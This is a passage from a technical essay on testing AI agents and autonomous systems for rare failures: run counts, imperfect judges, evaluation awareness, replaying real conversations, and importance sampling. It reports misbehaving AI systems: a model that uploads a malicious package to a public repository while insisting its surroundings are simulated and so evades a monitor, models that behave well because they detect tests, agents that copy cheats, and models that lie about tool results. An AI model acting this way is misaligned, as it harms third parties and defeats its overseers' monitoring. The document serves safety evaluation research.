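A tester can drop the assumption that behaviour is uniform within a cell and measure an average instead. If the tester draws texts at random from everything that fits the cell, the results estimate the cell's average failure rate, however uneven the behaviour is. That average applies to real use only if each kind of text is as common in the tests as in use. Alternatively, the tester can split the cell, for instance by the number of turns since the reminder. This removes one source of unevenness but multiplies the number of cells to test.

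### How many runs does each cell need?

A deterministic controller with rounded inputs needs one run per cell, which is how Jia and Rinard could sweep 860,672 combinations in under a second. An agent that samples its answers needs many. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 runs without a failure. Twelve factors that are each on or off make 4,096 cells, so the total is

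$$4{,}096 \times 3{,}000 = 12{,}288{,}000 \text{ runs}.$$

That is about 20 times as many as Järviniemi and colleagues collected in their propensity study. It is feasible for short tasks. At a minute per run, with a thousand runs in parallel, the tests would take eight and a half days. The security exercises in Anthropic's incidents ran for 10 to 34 hours each. At 10 hours per run, the same number of runs would take about 14,000 years of total running time.

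Even 12.3 million clean runs would not give 95% confidence in all the cells together. If every cell had a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, about 200 of the 4,096 would still produce 3,000 clean runs by luck. To have 95% confidence that every cell is below the limit, the tester can divide the permitted 5% error among the cells:

$$(1 - 0.001)^n = \frac{0.05}{4{,}096}, \qquad n \approx 11{,}300.$$

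This brings the total to about 46 million runs.

A separate bound for each cell is unnecessary when failures are minor and only their frequency matters. If all cells are equally common in use, 3,000 clean runs drawn from all of them together show that the average failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. However, the agent could fail every time in four of the 4,096 cells and still have an average below that limit. The average would hide the most important failure if one of those four cells is "the agent has access to payments and the user is away".

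Testers can also share information between cells. The seven tests that cover every pair of twelve factors would need only 21,000 runs at 3,000 each, and a logistic model can estimate the rate in cells with few runs or none. Both methods save runs by assuming that larger combinations of factors have no unexpected effects.

### Does the judge recognise failures?

For two aircraft, the judge calculates the distance between them and compares it with 500 feet. *Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011) calls a judge *sound* if every run it passes is correct. The paper notes that judges are rarely sound in practice, because most observe only part of what a program does. An earlier formal theory did not require soundness, only that the judge pass every correct program, so even a judge that passes everything would qualify.

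A judge that overlooks half of all failures doubles the bound that a clean record gives. In general, if the judge catches a share $s$ of failures, a run has only a chance $ps$ of ending in a recorded failure, so $n$ clean runs show that

$$p < \frac{3}{n s}.$$

After 3,000 runs with no reported failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.11% if the judge catches 90% of failures and 1% if it catches 10%. To keep the limit at 1 in 1,000 in all 4,096 cells, the tester would need 12.3 million runs with a judge that catches every failure, or 24.6 million with one that catches half.

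The formula treats $s$ as the same for all failures, but a language model judge may miss exactly those for which the agent has a plausible excuse. Anthropic tested this with a monitor that reads sessions after they end. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's written claims that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about 50%. These are shares of actions, so neither is $s$, but Anthropic concludes that the monitor would probably have missed the incident.

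Hiding the reasoning from the judge does not always help. In another incident, the monitor flagged the session only because the model had written that it caused harm. Without that text, the monitor would probably have missed this incident too.

Testers can at least measure how often the judge misses failures. They can plant known failures among the records and count how many it catches, much as software testers plant faults in a program to check their tests. If a judge catches all of 60 planted failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 5% on its miss rate, and the bound on the agent's failure rate rises only from $3/n$ to about $3.2/n$. This takes little effort, but it works only if the planted failures resemble the real ones. Before these incidents, few testers would have thought to plant a failure accompanied by an apparently sincere argument that nothing was real.

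A second check is to reread some of the runs that passed. In Vaid's study, a program flagged suspicious code, and language models that did not know the experimental condition then read every flagged submission and a random tenth of the others. If a tester rereads 300 of 3,000 passed runs and finds no failures, at most about 1% of the passed runs are hidden failures. This limit is ten times weaker than 1 in 1,000, so the tester has to reread a large sample if the original judge is poor.

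### Does the system act in tests as in use?

ACAS Xu issues the same advisory in a simulator and in the air when it receives the same seven numbers, because it receives no other information that could distinguish the two.

An agent receives many clues that it is being tested, from implausible dates to invented company names. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 language models records of conversations and coding sessions and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on the same kind of measure used for CHIVE's predictors, where guessing gives 0.5. Within each commercial family, the newest model did best. These results show that models can recognise tests when asked, but not how often they think about being tested unprompted or whether it changes what they do.

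Researchers call such recognition evaluation awareness. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), OpenAI describes how this awareness grew in its model o3, which it had studied with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. During a stretch of training that came before any safety training and contained no alignment tasks, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that someone was testing its alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%.

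The model also reasoned more about grading and oversight in general, which Schoen and Nitishinskaya call metagaming. In one test, the instructions told it not to use code for its calculations. The model considered whether anyone could tell if it used code, concluded that they could, and decided to obey. This was the correct action, but its reason for obeying would not apply when it believed nobody was watching.

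A simple calculation shows how much this could weaken a clean record. Suppose a model recognises a share $r$ of the tests and never fails in those, while the rest resemble real use. Only $n(1-r)$ of the $n$ runs then provide evidence about use, and the bound becomes

$$p < \frac{3}{n(1-r)}.$$

The bound rises by about a quarter if $r$ is 20.6%, and a hundredfold if $r$ is 99%. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so what it writes gives only a lower limit on $r$. In a test where o3 could falsify a log, written metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples between the end of that training and release, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to act well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

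The evidence that awareness of being tested changes behaviour is mixed. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on work at Apollo Research, Hobbhahn describes experiments that edited o3's reasoning. Removing remarks about being in a test made covert behaviour more common, and inserting them made it less common. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study of open-weight reasoning models in which similar edits had small effects at most. A tester therefore can't assume that the same correction will work for every model.

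Awareness can also make a model behave worse in tests, if it does things in a simulation that it would avoid in reality. A developer might then dismiss a failure because the model treated the test as a simulation with nothing at stake. The Claude Mythos 5 incident shows why this is dangerous. The model reached the real internet early in its exercise and uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. It kept writing throughout that its surroundings were simulated.

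Anthropic showed each result from the session, by itself, to separate copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be likely products of real systems. During the session, the model clearly interpreted the evidence that way in only 1% of its actions. Anthropic then replayed the moment before the model committed to the upload and added stronger signs that the target was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at roughly 45%. Only a line explicitly stating that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route.

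A model that behaves badly only when it believes it is in a simulation is still dangerous, because it can hold that belief on the real internet. Repeating the scenario in tests cannot settle how newer models would act on the real internet. In Anthropic's simulated version, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was fake.

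The usual reply is to make tests more realistic, for example by replaying real users' conversations. Hobbhahn says that building a test now includes a phase of convincing the model that it is not being tested, and that this takes much longer. Tests also have to become more realistic as models get better at detecting them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a model because the model so often wrote that it was being tested.

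Another reply uses the model's internals. Hua et al. (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to write a certain kind of code annotation more often in tests than in use, then adjusted its activations so that it acted during tests as it would in use. Because they had created the difference themselves, they could check that the adjustment removed it. With an ordinary model, nobody knows in advance how its behaviour in use differs from its behaviour in tests.

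### Do conditions stay as they were?

The ACAS Xu tables and the equations of motion stay fixed between certification and flight. Traffic may change, but that affects only how often each encounter occurs, which doesn't matter if a sweep has proved every encounter safe.

An agent's developer may replace the model every few months, and updates often help but rarely in every respect. Anthropic's release report for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) describes improvements over Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures, but also small setbacks such as greater susceptibility to harmful standing instructions.

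Rerunning the old tests after an update detects only changes that those tests can measure. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with tasks that reward a model for accepting that it cannot finish. The version without these tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the variation seen between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. In its release report (June 2026), Anthropic rated the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8. In the simulated scenario Anthropic built after the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 39%. Anthropic now regards leaving out the tasks as a mistake.

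Adding a new tool as a thirteenth factor doubles the number of cells from 4,096 to 8,192. If the tool is always available from then on, every earlier run belongs to the half of the cells that no longer occurs. The open internet connection in Anthropic's exercises was in effect such a tool, and the testers did not know they had supplied it.

Users adapt too. Someone who finds a wording that makes an agent skip a check can reuse it and share it. A wording that appeared in one in a million requests during testing could then appear in one in a thousand, with no change to the agent.

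Agents can even change one another's conditions. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. When honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later, although the model's weights stayed the same. A tester who examined the agents only in that first round would have underestimated the later rate by almost two thirds.

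Developers can reply that they control many of these changes. They can keep a tested version in service, repeat the tests whenever the model or its tools change, and start each task in a fresh session. Vaid found some support for fresh sessions. When the conversation continued, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in 70% of cases, compared with 32% for agents that had first worked with an empty file. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Regular retesting can reveal gradual change, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) presents a method for this. However, it describes evaluation awareness as the blind spot of any behavioural instrument.

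### What more testing can repair

More runs are enough to satisfy the premise about repetition, and the tester can calculate in advance how many are needed. They also make up for uneven behaviour within cells if the tester knows which texts are common in use and samples them at the right frequencies. If the judge is weak, more runs of the agent help little until the tester has tested the judge with planted failures and rereading.

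More runs under the listed conditions don't show whether the list is complete. Another million runs of Vaid's lone agents would have estimated the 7% more precisely, but they would not have revealed the effect of a teammate's cheat. The missing condition has to come from outside the list, through records of real use, an incident or a tester's new idea. Otherwise, the developer has to prevent unlisted conditions from arising.

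More tests of the same kind cannot show that a system acts the same way in use, because a model that recognises the first thousand as tests will probably recognise the next thousand too. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues for this reason that evaluators need access to models' internals. The other source of evidence is observation of the system in real use, which is limited to behaviour that the judge can recognise.

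Stability falls between these cases. Repeating the tests covers a new model or tool, if the developer knows about it. Users and other agents change the conditions after testing ends, so the developer has to keep monitoring the system in use.

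## Sampling from expected use to estimate failure rates

A tester who cannot list every condition that matters can draw test cases at random from the situations expected in use. The results let the tester estimate how often the system will fail in use, even if the tests don't cover every case. Conditions that nobody thought of can still appear in the sample, about as often as they do in use.

### Why the size of the input does not matter

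Let $D$ be the reference distribution, meaning the stated distribution of inputs in use. Let $F(x)$ be 1 if the system fails on input $x$, and 0 otherwise. The failure rate is

$$p = \Pr_{x \sim D}\big(F(x) = 1\big).$$

The rule-of-three bound depends only on the number of independent draws from $D$, not on how many numbers $x$ contains. Three thousand runs without a failure give an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate, whether the system is a controller with seven inputs or a robot with a camera. A grid sweep, by contrast, needs more runs with every added input.

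Sampling needs fewer tests because it proves less. Even if no sampled test fails, the system could still have failures anywhere, as long as it rarely encounters them, and the sample doesn't show where they are.

The sample also has to represent use. Suppose that a share $w$ of real use consists of situations missing from the sample. The system might fail in all of them, so $n$ clean runs show only that

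$$p < (1-w)\,\frac{3}{n} + w.$$

If the test sample omits 1% of expected use, no number of runs can bring the upper bound on the failure rate below 1%. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, also require test cases to represent expected use, and they add that a reliability figure describes a product in one environment. For example, the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another.

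### The classic limit

Even a perfectly representative sample has to be very large if the acceptable failure rate is tiny. Butler and Finelli calculated how large it must be for flight control software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A program answers each input either rightly or wrongly, but the inputs arrive unpredictably, so failures look random from outside. At 10 inputs a second, the program receives 360,000 inputs during a 10-hour flight. To keep the chance of failure on a flight to one in a billion, it may fail on only about 2.8 inputs in 10^15.

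A system that just meets this requirement runs for an average of 10^10 hours, or about 1.14 million years, before it fails. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would take 114 years to produce one failure, and one failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate.

Testing faster than real time helps only if a system rarely receives inputs. A program that gets one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to process it would need 16 days of testing. Flight software runs continuously and usually needs most of its computer's capacity, so its tests can't run much faster than real time. Checking whether an answer is right can also take longer than producing it.

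Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit by asking what a clean record says about the future. For an observer with no other evidence, the chance that a system will run for a further time $t$, after a time $t_0$ without failure, is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

A system that has run for a thousand hours without failing therefore has a 50% chance of running for another thousand without failing. It would need a billion failure-free hours to have the same chance of surviving a billion more, unless the observer already had strong reasons to trust it.

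Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. The distance that cars would have to cover without a death, to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher, is

$$n = \frac{\ln(1 - 0.95)}{\ln(1 - 1.09 \times 10^{-8})} \approx \frac{2.996}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

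A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour cover 21.9 million miles a year, so this would take 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take far longer, because the relative error depends on the number of deaths observed. An estimate that precise requires $(1.96/0.2)^2 \approx 96$ deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

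Injuries are much easier to study. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the failure-free distance is about 3.9 million miles, which the hundred cars could drive in 65 days. Waymo's driverless cars have since driven roughly the distance in the first calculation, but they did so while carrying passengers, after the deployment decision that such a test is supposed to inform.

In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests affordable. The doubt now, they wrote, was instead whether the test equipment and the judge could be trusted. They also denied having set any fixed numerical limit, since what a tester can show depends on the system and the evidence available.

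### Replaying real conversations with a new model

A chatbot is unusually easy to test this way, because its developer has records of real use and can run many copies in parallel. In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, described how OpenAI uses these records to forecast the behaviour of a model before releasing it. The method has five steps:

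1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each known behaviour, and use its rate in the new replies as the forecast.
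5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of behaviour, from hateful content to lying about the results of a tool, and another model graded the final reply in each conversation. The sample excluded business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, so the forecasts apply only to the remaining traffic.

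The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts before release, then improved the method and registered new ones in April, after release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with one of OpenAI's usual test sets, made up of conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The test set covers nine of the 20 behaviours. Over three releases, the rates of these nine changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases (92%). The test set did so in seven (54%), which is close to chance. Three of its six misses concerned extremist content, where every model had a perfect score on the test set, so it could not show any change.

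Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 pairs of behaviour and release. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because some behaviours are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that repeats the rates of GPT-5.2.

The researchers had registered the prediction that the simulation would beat this "nothing changes" forecast. It did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse, so the result gives the prediction no support. A few of the rates, per 100,000 replies, show why:

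| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, but it also predicted that fabricated facts would halve, and they became more common. It beat a forecast of no change for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the 9 others. Developers most need forecasts for behaviours that are about to change, but they cannot know in advance which ones will change.

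The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was for a fall, but the rate tripled, which left the forecast 21 times too low. Yet the same behaviour provides the best evidence for the audit in step 3. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found it when they later audited a simulated release of that model. It was the only new kind of misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT over these releases, so the evidence is a single success with a fairly common behaviour.

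OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors about ten times larger. This is precise enough to distinguish a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 replies from one that occurs once in 100,000, but often too coarse to show whether a new model is slightly safer than the old one.

### Where the errors came from

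A forecast can be wrong because users talk to the new model about different things, or because the replay differs from the real service. Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations separates the two:

$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{actual rate}} = \frac{\text{replay on GPT-5.2 conversations}}{\text{replay on GPT-5.4 conversations}} \times \frac{\text{replay on GPT-5.4 conversations}}{\text{actual rate}}.$$

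The first ratio measures the shift in conversations, and the second measures the effect of the replay environment, since the model and the conversations are the same on both sides. The two errors can partly cancel.

The environment caused most of the largest errors, probably including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect replay, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live service, and they have since fixed it. They also found that rates often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, though OpenAI was changing the models' standing instructions at the same time. Using only the latest conversations might therefore reduce the first kind of error.

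OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) suggests that the replay has improved. For disallowed content, replaying GPT-5.5 on its own conversations gave estimates that were off by a median factor of 1.2. But OpenAI could not fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the method. Comparing forecasts with outcomes makes this kind of testing accountable, but it requires a developer to keep the old method running long enough to check its forecasts.

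### Can the model tell that it is a replay?

Replaying real conversations also removes many of the clues that a model is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of conventional tests. The model reasoned about grading or oversight in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.076% of replays, but in 62% to 76% of samples from two groups of alignment tests.

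When replays show no failures, it is therefore much less likely that the model behaved well only because it recognised a test. These figures come from ordinary chat, however, where a replay needs little more than the text of the conversation.

### Agents that use tools

An agent's next step may depend on files, websites and services that have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI's employees had given an agent.

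The simulating model had four aids: the record of the original task, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool calls with their responses, and read-only access to network services. A judge model saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. Without the aids, it picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all four, this rose to 49.5%, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

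The judge was GPT-5.4, so a stronger model might notice the difference. The record of the original task also helps less when the new agent takes a different path from the old one, which is when the test matters most. Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own tasks did give rates of misaligned behaviour similar to the real ones, which supports the method.

OpenAI now uses this kind of simulation to compare agents before release. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, so a judge that relies on this reasoning could miss more failures. If the judge caught half the share of failures it caught before, flags would halve even if behaviour stayed the same. OpenAI's other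 tests also found Astra better at staying within its permitted scope, so at least part of the drop probably reflects better behaviour.

### The smallest rate an audit can detect

A new kind of misbehaviour has to appear several times in a sample before an audit is likely to detect it. Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release and found no new kinds. To calculate an upper limit on the rate of new misbehaviour from this result, they assumed that the audit would detect any kind that appeared at least ten times, and that at most ten new kinds exist.

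A behaviour with a rate of 0.00286% would appear 20 times on average in 700,000 conversations, and the chance of fewer than ten appearances is about 0.5%. With ten such behaviours, the chance of missing at least one is at most 5%. The clean audit therefore supports the claim that no new kind of misalignment occurs in more than about 0.003% of conversations.

The assumption that the audit never misses a behaviour that appears ten times is hard to check. The limit is also high for a popular service, because at 100 million replies a day, a behaviour just below it would occur nearly 3,000 times daily. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million simulated ones. Estimating such rates therefore requires methods that make failures more likely and then correct the estimate for that increase.

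A replay also generates only one reply, following a conversation the old model helped write. If the new model tends to lead users into trouble over many turns, the old conversations may never reach that point. In early experiments, however, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

### Repeating the method with public data

Outside testers cannot see users' private conversations with a developer's models. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) instead uses WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for sharing their chats. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer models write the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of 19 behaviours with the rates in real use.

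For 95% of the forecasts, the error was within a factor of about 11 in either direction. Although this range is wide, the rates span four orders of magnitude, so the forecasts can still separate common failures from rare ones. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, which used three of the models, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. Predictions based on WildChat were correct 63.9% of the time about which of two models would do better on a behaviour.

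The public data worked worst for six categories of behaviour involving tools and long tasks, such as falsely claiming to have finished the work. Errors for these categories were about 37 times larger than for the others. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting, so the sample contains little that resembles an agent's work.

Researchers can also use public data to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four developers on 10,000 of the conversations and asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything misaligned. For the 11 models that also had published results from Petri, a tool that invents high-stakes test scenarios, the two rankings were almost identical. This could mean that a model's behaviour in ordinary conversations is some guide to its behaviour when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also offer a less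 encouraging explanation, that Petri's overall score largely reflects ordinary failures such as made-up facts.

### Robots

A robot's records are harder to replay than a chatbot's. A judge can often tell from one reply whether a chatbot misbehaved, but one movement rarely shows whether a robot will fail. In the braking benchmark, the controller acts 20 times a second, so a car at 30 metres per second travels 1.5 metres between actions. Feeding a recorded image to a new controller shows whether it would brake at that moment. But if the new controller acts differently from the old one, later images in the recording no longer match where the car would be.

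The test needs new images from that point on, which a world model could generate, as the simulating model generates responses from an agent's tools. But the world models in the studies described earlier often missed failures, so the estimated rate would probably be too low. A tester could measure this bias as Williams and colleagues measured theirs, by running the old controller in the world model from scenes recorded in use and comparing its failure rate there with its real one. Using this bias to correct the new controller's estimate would work only if the world model misses the new controller's failures as often as the old one's.

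A tester can estimate the rate of common failures without simulation, by setting up a random sample of recorded scenes with a real robot. Serious injuries are much too rare to measure this way. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need other methods as well as test driving, and that some uncertainty would remain even then.

### First deployments

A product with no past users has no records to sample. Its developer can use records from a similar product, as Sheahan and Carroll did with old public chats, but has to argue that people will use the new product in the same way. The same problem arises when an existing product gains a new ability. If an email agent can now make payments, its earlier conversations don't show what users will ask it to buy. Williams and colleagues warn against taking their results as evidence that the method works after a change this large.

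A developer's good record with earlier products adds only limited confidence in the next one. If the last $n$ products all met their safety requirement, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will too at $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After five successes this is 6/7, or about 86%. The estimate assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and they knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

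The remaining option is to begin with limited use and collect records from it. Developers can use Littlewood and Strigini's formula for clean records to judge how fast to expand the release. If a system has handled 10,000 tasks without failure, the chance that it will handle the next 1,000 without failure is 10,000/11,000, or 91%. For the next 10,000, the chance is 50%. A developer who doubles the total at each stage should therefore be prepared for a failure at any stage. This is acceptable only if people can notice the failure and limit the damage. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini suggest that society could openly accept a looser safety requirement early in a system's life, as a political decision about risk.

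OpenAI restricted Astra's use inside the company at first, then made it more widely available to employees as a coding agent. The early users may differ from the later ones. In its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treats results from its employees' coding tasks mainly as evidence about internal use, because outside customers use the model differently.

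## Finding rare failures and estimating their probability

Some failures are too rare to appear in a replay of real conversations. To study them, testers steer the tests to make failures more likely, then estimate how often the failures would have occurred without the steering.

### Three tasks

Corso and colleagues divide the work into three tasks. Let $x$ be the disturbances to a system during one run, such as gusts of wind or another pilot's turns, and let $p(x)$ be how likely they are. The simulator turns $x$ into a sequence of states $f(x)$, and $\psi$ is the set of sequences that satisfy the safety requirement.

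| Task | Formula |
|---|---|
| Falsification: find any failure | find $x$ such that $f(x) \notin \psi$ |
| Find the likeliest failure | $\arg\max_x\, p(x)$ such that $f(x) \notin \psi$ |
| Estimate the failure probability | $P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x) \notin \psi\}\big]$ |

Most falsification methods minimise some measure of safety, such as the closest distance between two aircraft, and stop when it falls below the limit. Falsification does not use $p$, so the failure it finds may depend on disturbances that will never occur together in practice.

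### Looking for the likeliest failure

For many systems, a search can almost always find some failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the lane too late for any driver to avoid a collision. The method therefore looks for the most probable path to a failure.

Adaptive stress testing uses a learning algorithm to search for likely failures. At each step, the algorithm chooses a disturbance $x_t$ and receives a score of $\log p(x_t \mid s_t)$, where $s_t$ is the current state. It receives a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. Because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure has the highest total score.

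Suppose a controller balances a pendulum against random pushes drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the pendulum falls if four pushes in a row add up to 4. The log-density of each push $x_t$ is $-x_t^2/2$ plus a constant. Ignoring the constants, a single push of 4 followed by three of 0 totals −8, while four pushes of 1 total −2. The second sequence is $e^6 \approx 400$ times as likely, so the search should report steady pushes in one direction rather than a single violent one.

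Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for piloted aircraft. The simulator includes models of the sensors, aircraft and pilots. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that the search controls these indirectly, by choosing the seeds for the simulator's random number generators. The same seeds reproduce the same encounter, so the search can return to a promising moment and try a different continuation without knowing the simulator's internal state. A variant runs two systems side by side and looks for encounters in which only one fails. Lee and colleagues used this variant to compare ACAS X with the system it was meant to replace.

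The most likely failure is a good candidate to fix first, but finding it is not enough to estimate the failure rate, because thousands of less likely paths may together account for most failures.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates the rate by drawing tests from a distribution $q$ in which failures are common, called the proposal, and giving each failure a weight that corrects for the change:

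$$\hat P_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}\{x_i \text{ fails}\}.$$

If the proposal makes a disturbance a thousand times more common than it really is, each failure it causes counts as a thousandth of a failure.

Simplify the pendulum to a single random push, and suppose it falls whenever the push to the right exceeds 4 standard deviations. The true failure probability is about 3.2 in 100,000. If the tester draws pushes from a normal distribution centred on 4 instead of 0, half of the runs fail, and a failure at $x$ has the weight

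$$\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = e^{\,8-4x}.$$

A failure at 4 counts as 0.000335 of a failure, and one at 5 counts as 0.000006. With 1,000 runs, the standard error of the estimate is about 7% of the true value. Plain sampling would need about 7 million runs to be as accurate.

If the pendulum also falls to the left when the push is below −4, the true failure probability doubles. The estimate stays the same, because the proposal has less than a one in 10^15 chance of generating such a push in any one run. The method is still unbiased in theory, since such a push would have an enormous weight, but in practice the tester would get half the true probability every time, with a small spread that makes the estimate look reliable.

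In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) tested a standard method, the cross-entropy method, on a pendulum with 20 random pushes per run. It learned to push in only one direction, and its estimates of the failure probability were on average 54% too low, with a standard deviation of only 5 percentage points. Their own method trains a small neural network to choose the distribution of each disturbance from the current state, so it can push the pendulum further in the direction it is already leaning.

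The table gives the average size of the error, as a share of the true failure probability, with 50,000 runs per estimate.

| System | Failures per 100,000 runs | Plain sampling | Cross-entropy method | State-dependent proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2.0 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car at a pedestrian crossing | 5.9 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
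| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 6.6 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

Plain sampling did badly on the pendulum because 50,000 runs contain only one failure on average. The "true" values are also estimates, taken from 10 million plain runs. For the pendulum, those runs contain about 200 failures, which gives a standard error of 7%. The smallest errors in the table are therefore no larger than the uncertainty in the "true" values.

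The correction also works for camera-based systems if the tester varies physical factors instead of pixels. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) tested a neural network that detects runways in simulated images, varying only the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. They fitted a fast statistical model to the results so far and used it to choose the next tests, some where the model was uncertain, some on the predicted boundary between success and failure, and some where failures seemed likely. The network missed the runway in 571 of these 999 tests.

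That 57% reflects where the search sampled. After weighting every combination of angle and distance by how often it should occur, Moss and colleagues estimated a failure probability of 0.58%, so plain sampling would have found about six failures. The estimate depends on the fitted model's predictions between the tested points and on the assumed distribution of approaches, in which angles vary around 3 degrees with a standard deviation of half a degree. Moss and colleagues stress the dependence on this distribution and recommend learning it from flight records.

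### One in a million in six stages

Subset simulation reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare events, without requiring the tester to design a proposal. To do this, it scores how severe each run was, for example by the largest angle the pendulum reached.

1. Run the system on 1,000 random cases and keep the 100 most severe. The mildest of these sets a threshold that about a tenth of all cases reach.
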